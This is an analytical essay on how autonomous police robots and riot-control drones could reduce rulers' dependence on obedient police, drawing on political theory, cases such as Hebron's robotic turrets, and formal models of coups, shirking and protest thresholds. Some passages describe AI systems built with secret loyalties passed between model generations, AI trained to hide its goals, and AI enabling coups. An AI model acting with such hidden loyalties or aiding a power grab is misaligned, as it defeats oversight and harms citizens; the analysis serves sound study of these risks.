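# Autonomous police robots and riot-control drones: what they would change about state force against protest

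## Police robots, riot-control drones and why police obedience matters

Police robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them for the police. They include bomb-disposal vehicles, four-legged walkers and drones. Riot-control drones are uncrewed aircraft that police fly over a crowd to film it, address it or drop tear gas on it. Both matter politically because governments have so far needed people to suppress protests, and those people have sometimes refused.

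Suppose a government orders three hundred officers to clear a square. The order passes from a minister to a commander, to unit leaders and then to the officers, and it works only if most of them carry it out. Some have relatives in the crowd. One unit leader radios that a barricade blocks his street, and waits. An officer fires tear gas well over people's heads. If enough of them behave like this, the square stays full, and everyone in it can see that the police would not clear it. Now suppose the government gives the same order to two hundred armed drones and ground robots that find and fire at people unaided. Somebody still has to give the order, and technicians still have to charge the machines and send them out, but nobody facing the crowd can decide to hold back.

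In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly in Seoul. Staff and members barricaded the doorways and pushed the soldiers back, but the soldiers did not fire on them. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it free and pointed it at her, then backed down after she asked whether he was not ashamed. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025), a law professor, contrasts this scene with automated forces, which he predicts would follow any order without hesitation or shame. He does not say whether anyone had ordered the soldiers in Seoul to shoot, so the episode is good evidence that soldiers on the spot had room for restraint, but weaker evidence that they disobeyed orders.

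### From the order to the arrest

A government's security forces are the police, paramilitary and military units it can send against a crowd. Clearing a square involves five steps: someone gives an order, units deploy, someone picks targets, someone uses force, and officers make arrests. Real operations skip steps and return to earlier ones, but the division is useful because people can obstruct each step in a different way.

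A commander who receives the order can refuse it, ask for it in writing, resign or leak it to a journalist. UN Human Rights' *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) states that no official should be punished for refusing an illegal order to use a less-lethal weapon, or for reporting one, and that a manifestly unlawful order does not excuse the person who obeys it. A government that intends to break the law is least likely to respect the protection from punishment.

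Deployment gives officers more ways to delay. They call in sick, arrive late, or wait for equipment they could do without. Some delay is good policing, and UN Human Rights advises officers to put off direct contact with the public where waiting makes violence less likely and endangers no one. This protects commanders who quietly disobey, because from the outside they can look the same as commanders who are calming things down.

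Officers facing a crowd choose whom to act against. They can go after a man throwing bottles and leave alone a woman sitting on the ground. The UN standards require something like this choice, since they prohibit force likely to cause moderate or severe injury when the only aim is to make a passive resister comply.

An officer who reaches the point of using force can still soften the order by shouting instead of striking, firing over people's heads, or stopping at a threat. UN Human Rights counts some threats as force, including pointing a weapon at a person to make them do something, even if no shot follows. The soldier in Seoul had arguably gone that far before he backed down.

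Arrests require more officers than any other part of protest policing. Officers have to hold people, carry them to vans, record who they are and later give evidence, and at any of these points they can let someone go. They also witness what their colleagues do. Tokson argues that full automation could remove potential whistleblowers by replacing officers. Machines leave video and logs, which can be better evidence than an officer's memory, but a government that owns the recordings can withhold them.

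### Three levels of autonomy

Robots differ in how much of this chain they can take over. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes autonomy as a spectrum. At one end, an operator steers the robot from a distance, perhaps with software that stops it hitting a wall. Further along, the robot carries out a task while a person monitors and can override it. At the far end, the operator sets a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, and the robot does the rest.

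For crowd control, three points on that spectrum are worth separating.

A remote-controlled system is a machine that a human operator controls from a distance, directing both its movement and its use of force. Every step still needs a person, although that person may be far from the crowd.

A supervised autonomous system selects and carries out actions itself, including choosing targets and using force, while a human watches and can stop it.

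Once sent out, a fully autonomous system selects people and uses force on them without a human decision in each case. People still give the order and launch the machines, but they have no further role until someone has to make arrests.

| Step | Remote-controlled | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Human | Human | Human |
| Deployment | Humans launch and steer | Humans launch, machine steers | Humans launch, machine steers |
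| Choice of target | Operator | Machine, subject to a human veto | Machine |
| Use of force | Operator | Machine, subject to a human veto | Machine |
| Arrest | Officers | Officers | Officers, unless the machine can hold people |
| If the human in charge does nothing | No force | Force goes ahead | Force goes ahead |

The last row matters most for obedience. An operator who doubts an order can keep a remote-controlled machine from using force by doing nothing. A supervised machine will go ahead unless the operator presses a stop button, and superiors can probably see him press it. Both arrangements leave a human "in control", but disobeying takes much more nerve when the machine is supervised.

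The US Department of Defense also classifies weapons by the human operator's role. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises it, the department's directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive has separate categories for weapons that a human supervises and can halt, and for weapons that engage only targets a human has selected. These definitions are for the American military, and no international forum has agreed on one, even for lethal autonomous weapons.

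The labels describe individual functions better than whole machines. As Isaacs and colleagues point out, the same robot may need a driver for some tasks, navigate under supervision for others and patrol alone. A drone that flies itself to the square but releases gas only when an officer presses a button has an autonomous flight system and a remote-controlled weapon. How the weapon is controlled determines whether the use of force still depends on an officer's obedience.

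### The machines in use so far

The machines that security forces are publicly known to have used against crowds are remote-controlled. Isaacs and colleagues found that police rarely use robots for force, and their best-known example, the bomb-disposal robot with which Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016, did not involve a crowd. Tear-gas drones are the main exception. When police in Chandigarh, in northern India, used one against a march in August 2026, an operator with a clear view of the site flew it, according to Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells*.

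Sula (2026), in *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, reports that Albanian police dropped tear gas from drones for the first time during the protests in Tirana that November. The Ukrainian agency UNN, in *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026), relied on videos from social media, noted that officials had not confirmed the drones' use, and did not say who or what was steering them. This omission is not evidence that the drones were autonomous.

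The most instructive case is the robotic guns that the Israeli army mounted in 2022 above the Al Arub refugee camp and in the city of Hebron, both in the occupied West Bank, to fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. Soldiers inside a guard tower fire them by pressing a button, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Software tracks targets and lets the operator lock the gun onto a particular part of a person's body, and the gun fires only after algorithms have assessed factors such as wind speed and distance. The chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that a human always selects the target and the munition. She has a commercial interest in saying so, though her statement is consistent with the rest of the account.

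A soldier still controls the turret remotely, but it removes an excuse he could use to spare someone. With a rifle, he can miss on purpose and blame the wind. The turret corrects for wind, so he must either decline to fire or lock onto the wrong thing. The army also told reporters that the system improves supervision of its soldiers. It meant this as a safeguard against abuse, and it may well be one, but the same supervision also lets a superior check whether a soldier failed to fire at the intended target.

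Remote control may also change how many people a government has to persuade. A reader replying to a post by Roff on the politics blog Duck of Minerva suggested that even riot robots that needed a lot of human supervision could shrink the loyal force a regime requires, because there could be fewer operators and their superiors could monitor them through digital records. This is conjecture, but it rightly focuses on the number of willing people a government needs, which can fall without full autonomy.

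### Disobedience and protest

Most of these machines carry less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, nets and electric-shock devices, which are meant to disable or disperse people without killing them. UN Human Rights defines less-lethal weapons as those whose expected use carries a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms. It avoids the word "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill. The way a machine delivers a weapon can add to the danger. For example, projectiles fired from the air or from a height are more likely to hit people in the head.

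Defection is any withdrawal of obedience by security forces. Its mildest form is shirking, where officers seem to obey an order but stand idle or aim to miss. The more serious forms are open refusal, desertion and changing sides. Shirking is the hardest form to count because it works by going unnoticed, and it is also the form that a target-tracking gun most directly threatens. Rulers who fear defection have long guarded against it without robots by building personalised security forces, staffed and commanded by people tied to the ruler by kinship, ethnicity or favour.

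The other side is the nonviolent campaign, a sustained, organised series of mass actions that pursues a political goal without relying on arms. Its methods include filling a square and noncooperation, which is the withdrawal of work, payment or compliance, as in strikes and boycotts. The difference between these methods matters when the police are machines, because tear gas can empty a street but does not make striking train drivers go back to work.

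Repression can also increase support for the people it targets, an effect called backfire. For example, a televised beating can bring out protesters who had previously stayed at home. It is unclear whether a beating by a machine would have the same effect, a weaker one or a stronger one.

A small change in one person's willingness to protest can determine whether a crowd forms. A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. If five neighbours have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first goes out alone, the second joins the first, the third joins those two, and so on until all five are marching. But if a drone overhead makes the second neighbour slightly more nervous, so that she waits for two others instead of one, the first neighbour protests alone and the other four stay at home.

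Autonomous weapons could raise or lower people's thresholds for joining a protest. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that such weapons, or even the threat of them, would frighten people away from peaceful assembly, which would mean higher thresholds. The organisation campaigns for a treaty against these weapons, but its prediction is plausible. Anger at the machines could also lower other people's thresholds, and the size of the crowd would then depend on whose thresholds moved further.

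### Two questions and indirect evidence

Machines could reduce a government's need for human consent to use force, and they could weaken mass movements, but either effect could occur without the other. A ruler might need only a tenth as many riot police and still fall to a general strike. Or the machines might save very little labour, because people must launch, repair and follow them, yet still scare enough people to keep public squares empty.

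No government is publicly known to have sent a fully autonomous riot squad against a crowd, so the evidence is indirect. Political theorists have argued about why rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders, and modellers have worked out what follows, on stated assumptions, when those people cannot refuse. Statistical studies compare past uprisings with and without defection, and case histories trace particular orders down the chain of command to see where they failed. The security forces in both were human. Psychologists and military researchers have studied whether people use force more readily at a distance or through a machine. Experiments and surveys test how protesters and onlookers react, usually to situations much milder than a violent crackdown. As far as anyone has shown, the drones reported over real crowds had human pilots. Patents and company brochures, including Chinese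 designs for riot robots, describe machines that someone hopes to build or sell, but these may never work in a street full of smoke. Laws and treaty proposals set out what governments may do, but a government fighting for its survival may ignore them.

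## The argument that machines would free rulers from needing willing police

Political theorists argued that rulers depend on willing helpers centuries before riot robots existed. One of the earliest was Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student whose *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. Part of his answer was that a tyrant buys support in layers. Five or six favourites share his plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred promote six thousand more to govern provinces and handle money. Through this chain, millions of people gain some small stake in the tyranny. La Boétie thought these dependants protected a tyrant much better than his guards did.

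David Hume's distinction between a ruler's subjects and his soldiers bears more directly on robots. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher reasoned that the governed always have force on their side, so those who govern have only opinion to support them. By this he meant people's belief that the government benefits them and that the ruler has a right to rule. But he did not think a ruler needed everyone's good opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead the mamluks, the soldiers who did the driving, "like men, by their opinion".

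Hume also explained why a tyrant could not rule by fear alone. One man can physically hurt only the people within his reach, so a tyrant is frightening only if others already obey him. A fleet of armed machines under one person's control would remove that limit.

Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, discussed machines in her account of why rulers depend on obedience. In *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), she used "power" for what people have when they act together, which depends on numbers, and "violence" for force that depends on tools. She wrote that governments have nearly always had far better weapons than rebels, but that this helps them only while soldiers and police obey. When obedience ends, the weapons can change hands within hours, as they did in the Hungarian Revolution. Even slaveholders, who were outnumbered by their slaves, relied more on solidarity with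 one another than on superior weapons.

Arendt allowed one possible exception to her claim that violence depends on power. Robot soldiers, she wrote, would eliminate "the human factor completely" and might let one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased. In 1969 she also cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". That forecast was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust predicted dates in this subject.

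Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action, turned the old idea into something protesters could use. Sharp, in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argued that every ruler draws power from sources that depend on the cooperation of the population, of institutions and of specialised personnel. A *Review Essay* on his work lists six sources and labels the view "the consent theory of power":

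- authority, meaning people's acceptance that the ruler is entitled to command
- human resources, meaning the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience and a shared ideology
- material resources, such as money, property and transport
- sanctions, meaning the punishments a ruler can inflict

If enough people withdraw their cooperation, the ruler loses these sources of power. "Consent" is a loose word for this cooperation, since an officer may despise the government and still obey it for his salary or because he fears a court martial. The theory requires only that he could stop obeying and that his ruler has to take this into account.

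### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the modern argument runs as follows.

1. No ruler can suppress a large protest alone. Others have to use force for him.
2. Those others have always been people who could refuse, so rulers have had to pay them, persuade them and avoid giving orders they would not carry out.
3. Machines could do their work in the street, including choosing people and using force on them.
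4. The machines would use force whenever their controller ordered it.
5. The people who run the machines would be so few, or so far from the crowd, that a ruler could easily secure their obedience.

Therefore a ruler with enough of these machines could suppress protests that his police would have refused to suppress.

This conclusion is narrower than Arendt's picture of one man with a button. To show that a ruler could ignore the population, the argument would also have to show that people have no other power over him through their work, their taxes or the offices they fill. A government that could clear any square in the country might still be unable to keep the ports open if dockworkers refused to work.

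### Who has applied it to machines

In a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, Roff based her version of the argument on the cost of loyalty. She drew on the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, political scientists who hold that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters they cannot do without. Autonomous weapons need no salary, status or favours, so a ruler who could use them to repress people cheaply might stop rewarding his coalition and instead frighten its members into supporting him. This version assumes only that police are expensive and might desert to someone who pays better, so it holds even if they have no conscience.

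The reader who suggested that remotely supervised robots could let a ruler rely on a smaller loyal force described the operators sitting unarmed in a few buildings. The ruler would need only a small number of armed loyalists to keep them at their desks. This version of the argument doesn't assume that machines choose their own targets, so it is the closest to the remote-controlled machines that police already have.

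*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways police, intelligence services and the army tie a government to its people. First, a government that badly harms the part of the population its forces come from risks that those forces will overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does. Second, an organisation or a single officer can refuse a particular order. One restraint can exist without the other. Suppose a president recruits his guards from his home province. They may fire on a crowd in the capital without hesitation, but he still cannot let their province starve. If he replaces them with machines, he no longer has to feed the province to keep his guards.

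In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, governments adopt AI because it is efficient and because rival states are adopting it. Citizens lose influence as a by-product, even without a would-be dictator.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, takes the argument furthest. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such systems could be loyal to a single person. They could replace civil servants and striking workers as well as troops, and later even the coup's own supporters. The report is mainly about seizing power, including in democracies, but refusal by soldiers matters in a coup for the same reason as in a protest. A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed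 out. The report states that all of this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published.

### The people behind the machines

One objection is that people must still build, program, charge and deploy the machines, and any of these people can refuse.

In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz conceded that no tyrant can do without helpers, but argued that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can justify arresting and killing dissidents. This is plausible, since a technician who changes a drone's battery may not know whether it will fly over a flood or a march. But the technician may find out later from the news, and Berkowitz offered no evidence about how technicians behave.

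Research on AI systems already in use offers some support to both sides. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six systems came into use, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. It found that authoritarian uses resulted from choices by developers, administrators and users, so people at many points could have chosen differently. But users often followed oversight rules so poorly that human oversight had no effect. None of the six systems is a riot robot, and the study relied on public records of secretive projects. Still, it gives reason not to assume that every person involved in a system is a safeguard.

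Relying on fewer people also changes the odds that refusals will stop an operation. In a hypothetical case, each of three hundred riot officers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. About fifteen refuse, and the other 285 can probably still clear the square. Now suppose a drone fleet needs twelve specialists, each with the same 5 per cent chance of refusing and no replacement. The chance that at least one refuses and grounds the fleet is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. If the ruler trains a spare for each post, both people have to refuse before it falls empty, and the chance of losing the fleet drops to about 3 per cent. He can also vet twenty-four people more thoroughly than three hundred, and pay each of them more.

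One person's refusal to follow orders can influence another's, and this probably also helps a ruler who relies on machines. Riot officers stand in a line and can see their colleagues lower their shields. Technicians spread across several depots see less of one another's doubts, and they do not see the crowd.

Commanders are a harder problem for a ruler. During the French unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle visited General Massu, a senior army commander. Arendt thought he went to seek the army's support, had to make concessions to get it, and would never have left Paris if commands had been enough. Replacing Massu's soldiers with machines would not have made the trip unnecessary unless de Gaulle controlled the machines himself. The premise that a ruler could easily secure the support of the people he still needs is therefore fairly convincing for technicians but much less so for generals.

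### Workers, taxpayers and officials

Riot machines would supply only some of the sources of power on Sharp's list. They would add to a ruler's sanctions and replace some of his human resources, but they cannot make people believe he is entitled to rule or provide the skills needed to run a power grid.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, but argue that this dependence varies and could shrink. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens' money less and tend to be more independent of them. If AI came to produce much of a country's output, its government could similarly rely on taxes from AI. Forethought adds that AI workers could replace strikers.

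These replies also assume an automated economy, which is a much larger assumption than the first. A ruler who bought two thousand riot drones next year would still need dockers, nurses and tax clerks. An oil state comes closer to not needing its citizens' work, even without advanced AI, especially if foreigners run its oilfields. So the combination to watch for is riot machines and income that does not depend on citizens' work. Roff similarly wrote that a leader's chances would depend on the type of regime, its free resources and foreign aid, and its technology.

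A ruler could also try to frighten people into working. Arendt thought this could succeed for a time. Stalin and Hitler had only human soldiers, but she thought Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced either of them instead of the British. But she thought that rule by terror eventually destroys the cooperation a country runs on. In her view, terror protected the Soviet regime very well against revolt, but officials abandoned Stalin's methods because they realised that continuing would paralyse the country.

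That is one reading of Soviet history, and paralysis can take a long time. Berkowitz wrote in 2013 that Bashar al-Assad of Syria had kept his position through violence but that his power was irreparably diminished. Assad did not fall until December 2024. People who hope that noncooperation will defeat a ruler whose machines follow his orders may have to wait as long, and the machines could make the wait more dangerous.

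Rulers also need officials to run ministries and courts. Roff granted this, but replied that every past system of terror relied on corruptible and fickle people, so nobody has yet seen an automated one. That is true, but the lack of a precedent is not evidence that such a system would last. She argued more carefully that some leaders might survive with such a system and that their example would attract others.

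### Machines that malfunction or serve someone else

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar, disputes the premise that machines would always use force on command. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because hackers can attack it from abroad, the state cannot deter it with the threat of prison, and it can only simulate loyalty. Veitch adds that AI may leave such states with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

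His point about punishment is weaker than it looks, at least for riot drones. States threaten soldiers because soldiers want other things, such as to stay alive or go home. A drone with no aims of its own doesn't need to be threatened. The point applies better to AI capable enough to pursue aims its owner did not intend, and a ruler may find such AI hard to avoid. A simple drone is predictable, but someone has to guide it through smoke and side streets. A machine that can manage a riot alone has to handle situations nobody tested, so its behavior is harder to predict. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems would not challenge authority or build independent power bases, but only "if successfully controlled".

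Machines would also tend to fail together, because drones running the same software share its flaws, whereas officers make up their minds separately, even if they influence one another. One bad update could ground a thousand drones, and one successful hack could redirect them all. A grounded fleet would help protesters as much as a mutiny would, but they would have a hard time causing one, because they could not persuade a drone as they sometimes can a conscript.

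Engineers could instead design the machines to refuse some orders. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since many people would press for military and government systems to obey the law. It recommends that autonomous military systems sometimes refuse orders even when a leader insists they are legal. In a democracy with working courts, this would preserve part of the restraint that human police provide. A dictator who pays for the machines can ask the supplier to leave this feature out. Tests can measure how often current AI systems refuse harmful orders, but they cannot show what a government would get from a supplier willing to remove the refusals.

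Even perfectly obedient machines have to obey somebody, and that person could become a rival to the ruler. La Boétie observed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. A ruler who relied on machines might face the same danger from a general, or from the head of the company that wrote the software. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached military robots. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their true goals, though Forethought calls this early deception basic and easy to discover.

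One person who controls ten thousand robots can overthrow the ruler, which no single soldier in an army of ten thousand can do. The ruler could keep the controls himself, but he probably cannot check the code. He could divide control among five people so that none can act alone, but then he needs their agreement and depends on a few others again, much like La Boétie's tyrant. Researchers can use formal models to work out when the danger of being overthrown outweighs the gain in obedience.

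The risk that the head of the drone force might depose the president does little to protect protesters. After such a coup, they would face the same drones under a new ruler. The risk helps them only if it deters the president from buying the drones.

### Whether robots would use less force

An officer's freedom to disobey can protect the crowd, but officers also use that freedom to do more than anyone ordered. They panic when a bottle lands nearby, or they chase and beat someone who has insulted them.

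A robot has no life to protect, so it never needs to fire in self-defence. It can stand and wait for an hour while people throw stones at it, which few people could do. It does not get angry or tired, or take revenge for an injured colleague. Its cameras and logs can record each shot, and its designers could prevent it from aiming at heads. The reader who commented on Roff's post similarly suggested that robots could reduce the force police use to protect themselves and rely more on nonlethal weapons. Roff mentions related arguments about war. Müller and Simpson expected autonomous weapons to be better at sparing civilians and avoiding excessive force, and Arkin argued that they would protect the soldiers on their own side.

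The obedience that would free rulers from needing willing police could also make policing less violent. If a commander orders officers to hold a line without striking anyone, and some of them strike people anyway, machines that followed the order exactly would reduce the violence. If he orders them to fire into the crowd and half of them aim high, such machines would increase it. The effect depends on whether officers typically exceed their orders or fall short of them, which will differ between a city with a cautious police chief and a regime fighting for survival.

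Two things could undo the benefit even under a cautious chief. The software might misclassify a raised phone as a weapon, causing the machine to hit the woman holding it. Commanders might also send the machines out more often. Sparrow, whom Roff cites, argued that autonomous weapons would make war more likely by making it easier to wage, and the same could happen with protests. A chief who now lets a sit-in continue because clearing it would endanger forty officers might clear it if only drones were at risk. Total injuries could then rise even if each operation were gentler than before.

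Gentler machines could also help a dictator. The same reader pointed out that robotic riot control might suppress protests without creating powerful symbols for the opposition. Drones that slowly pushed a crowd out of a square without badly hurting anyone would empty it just as completely as police beating protesters, but the footage might backfire less.

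## Formal models of repression with agents who cannot refuse

A formal model describes a simplified, imaginary situation with explicit rules. Researchers specify who can act, what each person wants and knows, and the drawbacks of each choice, then work out mathematically what everyone would do. Political scientists have built many models of rulers and their security forces, usually with human soldiers and police in mind. Researchers can also use these models to study machines by removing the soldier's ability to choose and solving the model again.

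### A general who might take over

An army strong enough to crush a revolt is also strong enough to remove the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) recounts how the Iraqi monarchy mobilised army units in 1958 to support the king of Jordan. The units marched on Baghdad instead, and the coup ended with the execution of the royal family. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. He argued that a ruler without loyal units has to keep trading the risk of a coup against the risk of a revolt.

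*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) reduces the problem to two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler picks the general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. After that, a threat arrives, which can be a foreign army or a revolt at home, and he has to fight it unless he has already failed in a coup. If he takes power and then loses to the revolt, he ends up with nothing.

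With slightly simplified symbols, the general stays loyal if

V × (K − b) ≤ c

K is the chance that the commander's coup would succeed, and V is the chance that his army would beat the revolt. His benefit from the current regime is b, on a scale where ruling the country himself is worth 1, and c is the cost of attempting a coup. The inequality compares his payoff from loyalty, V × b, with his payoff from a coup, V × K − c. The loyalty payoff is V × b because he keeps his benefits only if he beats the revolt.

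Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.4, c is 0.1 and K is 0.8. If the general would beat the revolt half the time, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which exceeds 0.1, so he takes over. If he would beat it only a quarter of the time, the left side falls to 0.1 and he stays loyal. A serious revolt makes him more loyal because he has little to gain from seizing a government that is about to fall. McMahon and Slantchev therefore think the usual version of the dilemma is wrong. In their model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat never suffers a coup, because she can keep the army weak enough to be safe. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than she does.

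But a weak army may lose to the revolt. If weapons are cheap enough, a ruler facing the stronger revolt would like to triple the army's strength. By the model's formula, this would raise the army's chance of beating the revolt from 25 to 50 per cent. It would also raise the chance of a successful coup to 92 per cent and the left side of the inequality to 0.26. The general would then take over, so the ruler leaves the army weak.

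If the ruler replaces the general and his army with machines that she commands herself and that cannot rebel, the inequality no longer applies, so she triples the strength of her force and doubles her chance of survival. Nobody in this model ever refuses to shoot at protesters. Machines would therefore help her even if her soldiers were willing to shoot, because she could safely arm the machines more heavily.

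If a general controls the machines, the inequality applies again, and he may be more tempted to seize power than before. McMahon and Slantchev note that coup plotters have to win over or neutralise the units outside the plot, and that this might be harder in a very large army. A general whose machines obey him has less need to do this. If that raises K from 0.8 to 0.95, then even against the stronger revolt the left side is 0.14, and the general who used to be loyal takes over. To prevent this, the ruler must give him fewer machines or find a general whose benefits under her are worth at least 0.55. So whether machines make her safer depends on whether she can control them without him.

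### Officers who pocket the budget

Most officers will never lead a coup, but they can let the ruler fall by making little effort to defend her. Chin and colleagues, drawing on earlier models including Scott Tyson's from 2018, describe an officer as comparing what he receives while the ruler lasts with what he could expect if he shirked and she fell. He has less reason to fire on a crowd if the next government would keep him on than if it would imprison him.

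Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, model this with money. The ruler gives a security chief a budget, B. He spends part of it, S, on actual security and keeps the rest. The more he spends, the likelier the regime is to survive. If it falls, he loses a fraction g of what he kept, while the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. For a fully competent chief, the best choice is

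S = B/2 − (1 − g)/(2g)

or nothing at all if that number is negative. Even a chief who would lose everything with the regime (g = 1) spends only half the budget on security. He protects the regime in order to protect his loot, and if he spent the whole budget he would have no loot to protect.

When the ruler's total wealth is 1 and g is 0.8, the chief's choice leads her to budget more and makes her less likely to survive. Her best budget is 0.625, of which less than a third reaches security, and she survives 19 per cent of the time. If everything she budgeted reached security, her best budget would be 0.5 and she would survive 50 per cent of the time.

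That calculation overstates the advantage of machines because setting S equal to B assumes that nobody steals, including the people the ruler would still need. A drone cannot steal, but the official who buys it can accept a bribe and the contractor can deliver only half the batteries. Such corruption may affect whether the ruler survives. In the model in *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018), a ruler is more likely to survive when her security agents can use their position only to gain political influence than when they can choose between influence and corruption. Automating the riot squad would do little to reduce corruption in the ministry that buys the robots.

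Replacing officers with machines could also remove one motive for repression. Frugé (2019), in *Repressive agent defections*, models a leader who cannot repress alone and whose agents can shirk. The leader has an incentive to repress in order to misrepresent her risk of removal, which deters agents from defecting. A ruler who did not rely on officers would not need a crackdown for that purpose, although she might still order one to frighten protesters.

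### Ten units, seven needed

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a government orders ten units to clear the capital, and the operation succeeds if at least seven obey. Each unit obeys with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of obedience and refusal, 176 have at least seven units obeying, so the operation succeeds about 17 per cent of the time.

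Now suppose the government replaces five units with machines that always obey. It then needs only two of the five remaining human units to obey. Of the 32 possible combinations of obedience and refusal among those five, 26 include at least two units that obey, so the chance of success rises to 81 per cent.

| Units replaced by machines | Human units that must obey | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
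| 0 | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 25% |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 1 of 4 | 94% |
| 7 | none | 100% |

Once the government has seven machines, it no longer needs its human units to obey, though they are still three-tenths of the force. Machines make much less difference to a force that is already loyal. If each human unit obeys with probability 0.8, the all-human operation succeeds 88 per cent of the time, and replacing five of the units with machines raises that to 99 per cent. These figures assume that the machines work. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a shared fault grounds all five at once, the less loyal force's chance of success falls from 81 per cent to 73.

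The model's least realistic assumption is that the units decide independently. Real units watch one another and hear the same news and rumours about whether the president is about to flee. In October 1989, the East German leadership ordered the Stasi, its secret police, to begin mass arrests, and the local offices ignored the order, according to Dragu and Gieczewski. If each office had decided by tossing a coin, some would probably have started arresting people.

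The model can allow for this by assuming that morale among the human units is good or bad with equal probability. Each unit obeys with probability 0.8 when morale is good and 0.2 when it is bad. The average is still 0.5, but the all-human operation now succeeds 44 per cent of the time instead of 17, and replacing five units with machines raises the figure only to 63 per cent instead of 81. If the human units always act as a block, the operation succeeds half the time with or without the five machines, because they are too few to supply the seven units needed on their own.

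The machines could also change what the human units decide. Dragu and Lupu (2018) show in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* that once opposition is strong enough, repression can become a coordination game, in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Agents who expect their colleagues to disobey will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to order repression.

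In the ten-unit example, suppose each commander wants only to be on the winning side. If all ten units are human, it is stable for everyone to obey and also for everyone to refuse. With five machines, refusal is still stable, because a commander who obeyed alone would bring the total to only six of the seven units needed. With six machines, it is no longer stable. Any one commander can supply the seventh unit, so none can count on the operation failing, and each would rather obey. Adding the sixth machine therefore leads the four remaining human units to obey as well. Commanders who refuse because they think shooting protesters is wrong would not respond this way.

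### Thresholds and hidden opinions

Protesters also decide by watching one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter formalised this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and everyone ends up rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window and nobody joins in. The two crowds differ by only one person, so an observer who inferred from the riot that the first crowd was much angrier would be wrong.

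This perfect ladder of thresholds is artificial, but Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds followed a bell curve. Take 100 people whose thresholds average 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds spread around the average, is 12, the protest stalls at about four people. If it is 13, just enough people have low thresholds to carry the protest past that point, and practically everyone joins. Now suppose fear of police drones makes each person in this second group wait for five more companions. The average rises to 30, and the protest stalls at one or two people instead of drawing nearly all 100.

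The economist Timur Kuran added an explanation of why governments and protesters are so bad at predicting these jumps. People who live under a repressive government often pretend to support it, which Kuran called preference falsification. He used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. A person's threshold depends on how much she privately dislikes the government and how dangerous it is to show it. Since people hide their dislike, nobody can see how close the country is to an uprising. Riot machines would make protesting more dangerous without making anyone like the government more. People could therefore protest less while growing angrier, and if the machines failed, a large crowd might come out very quickly.

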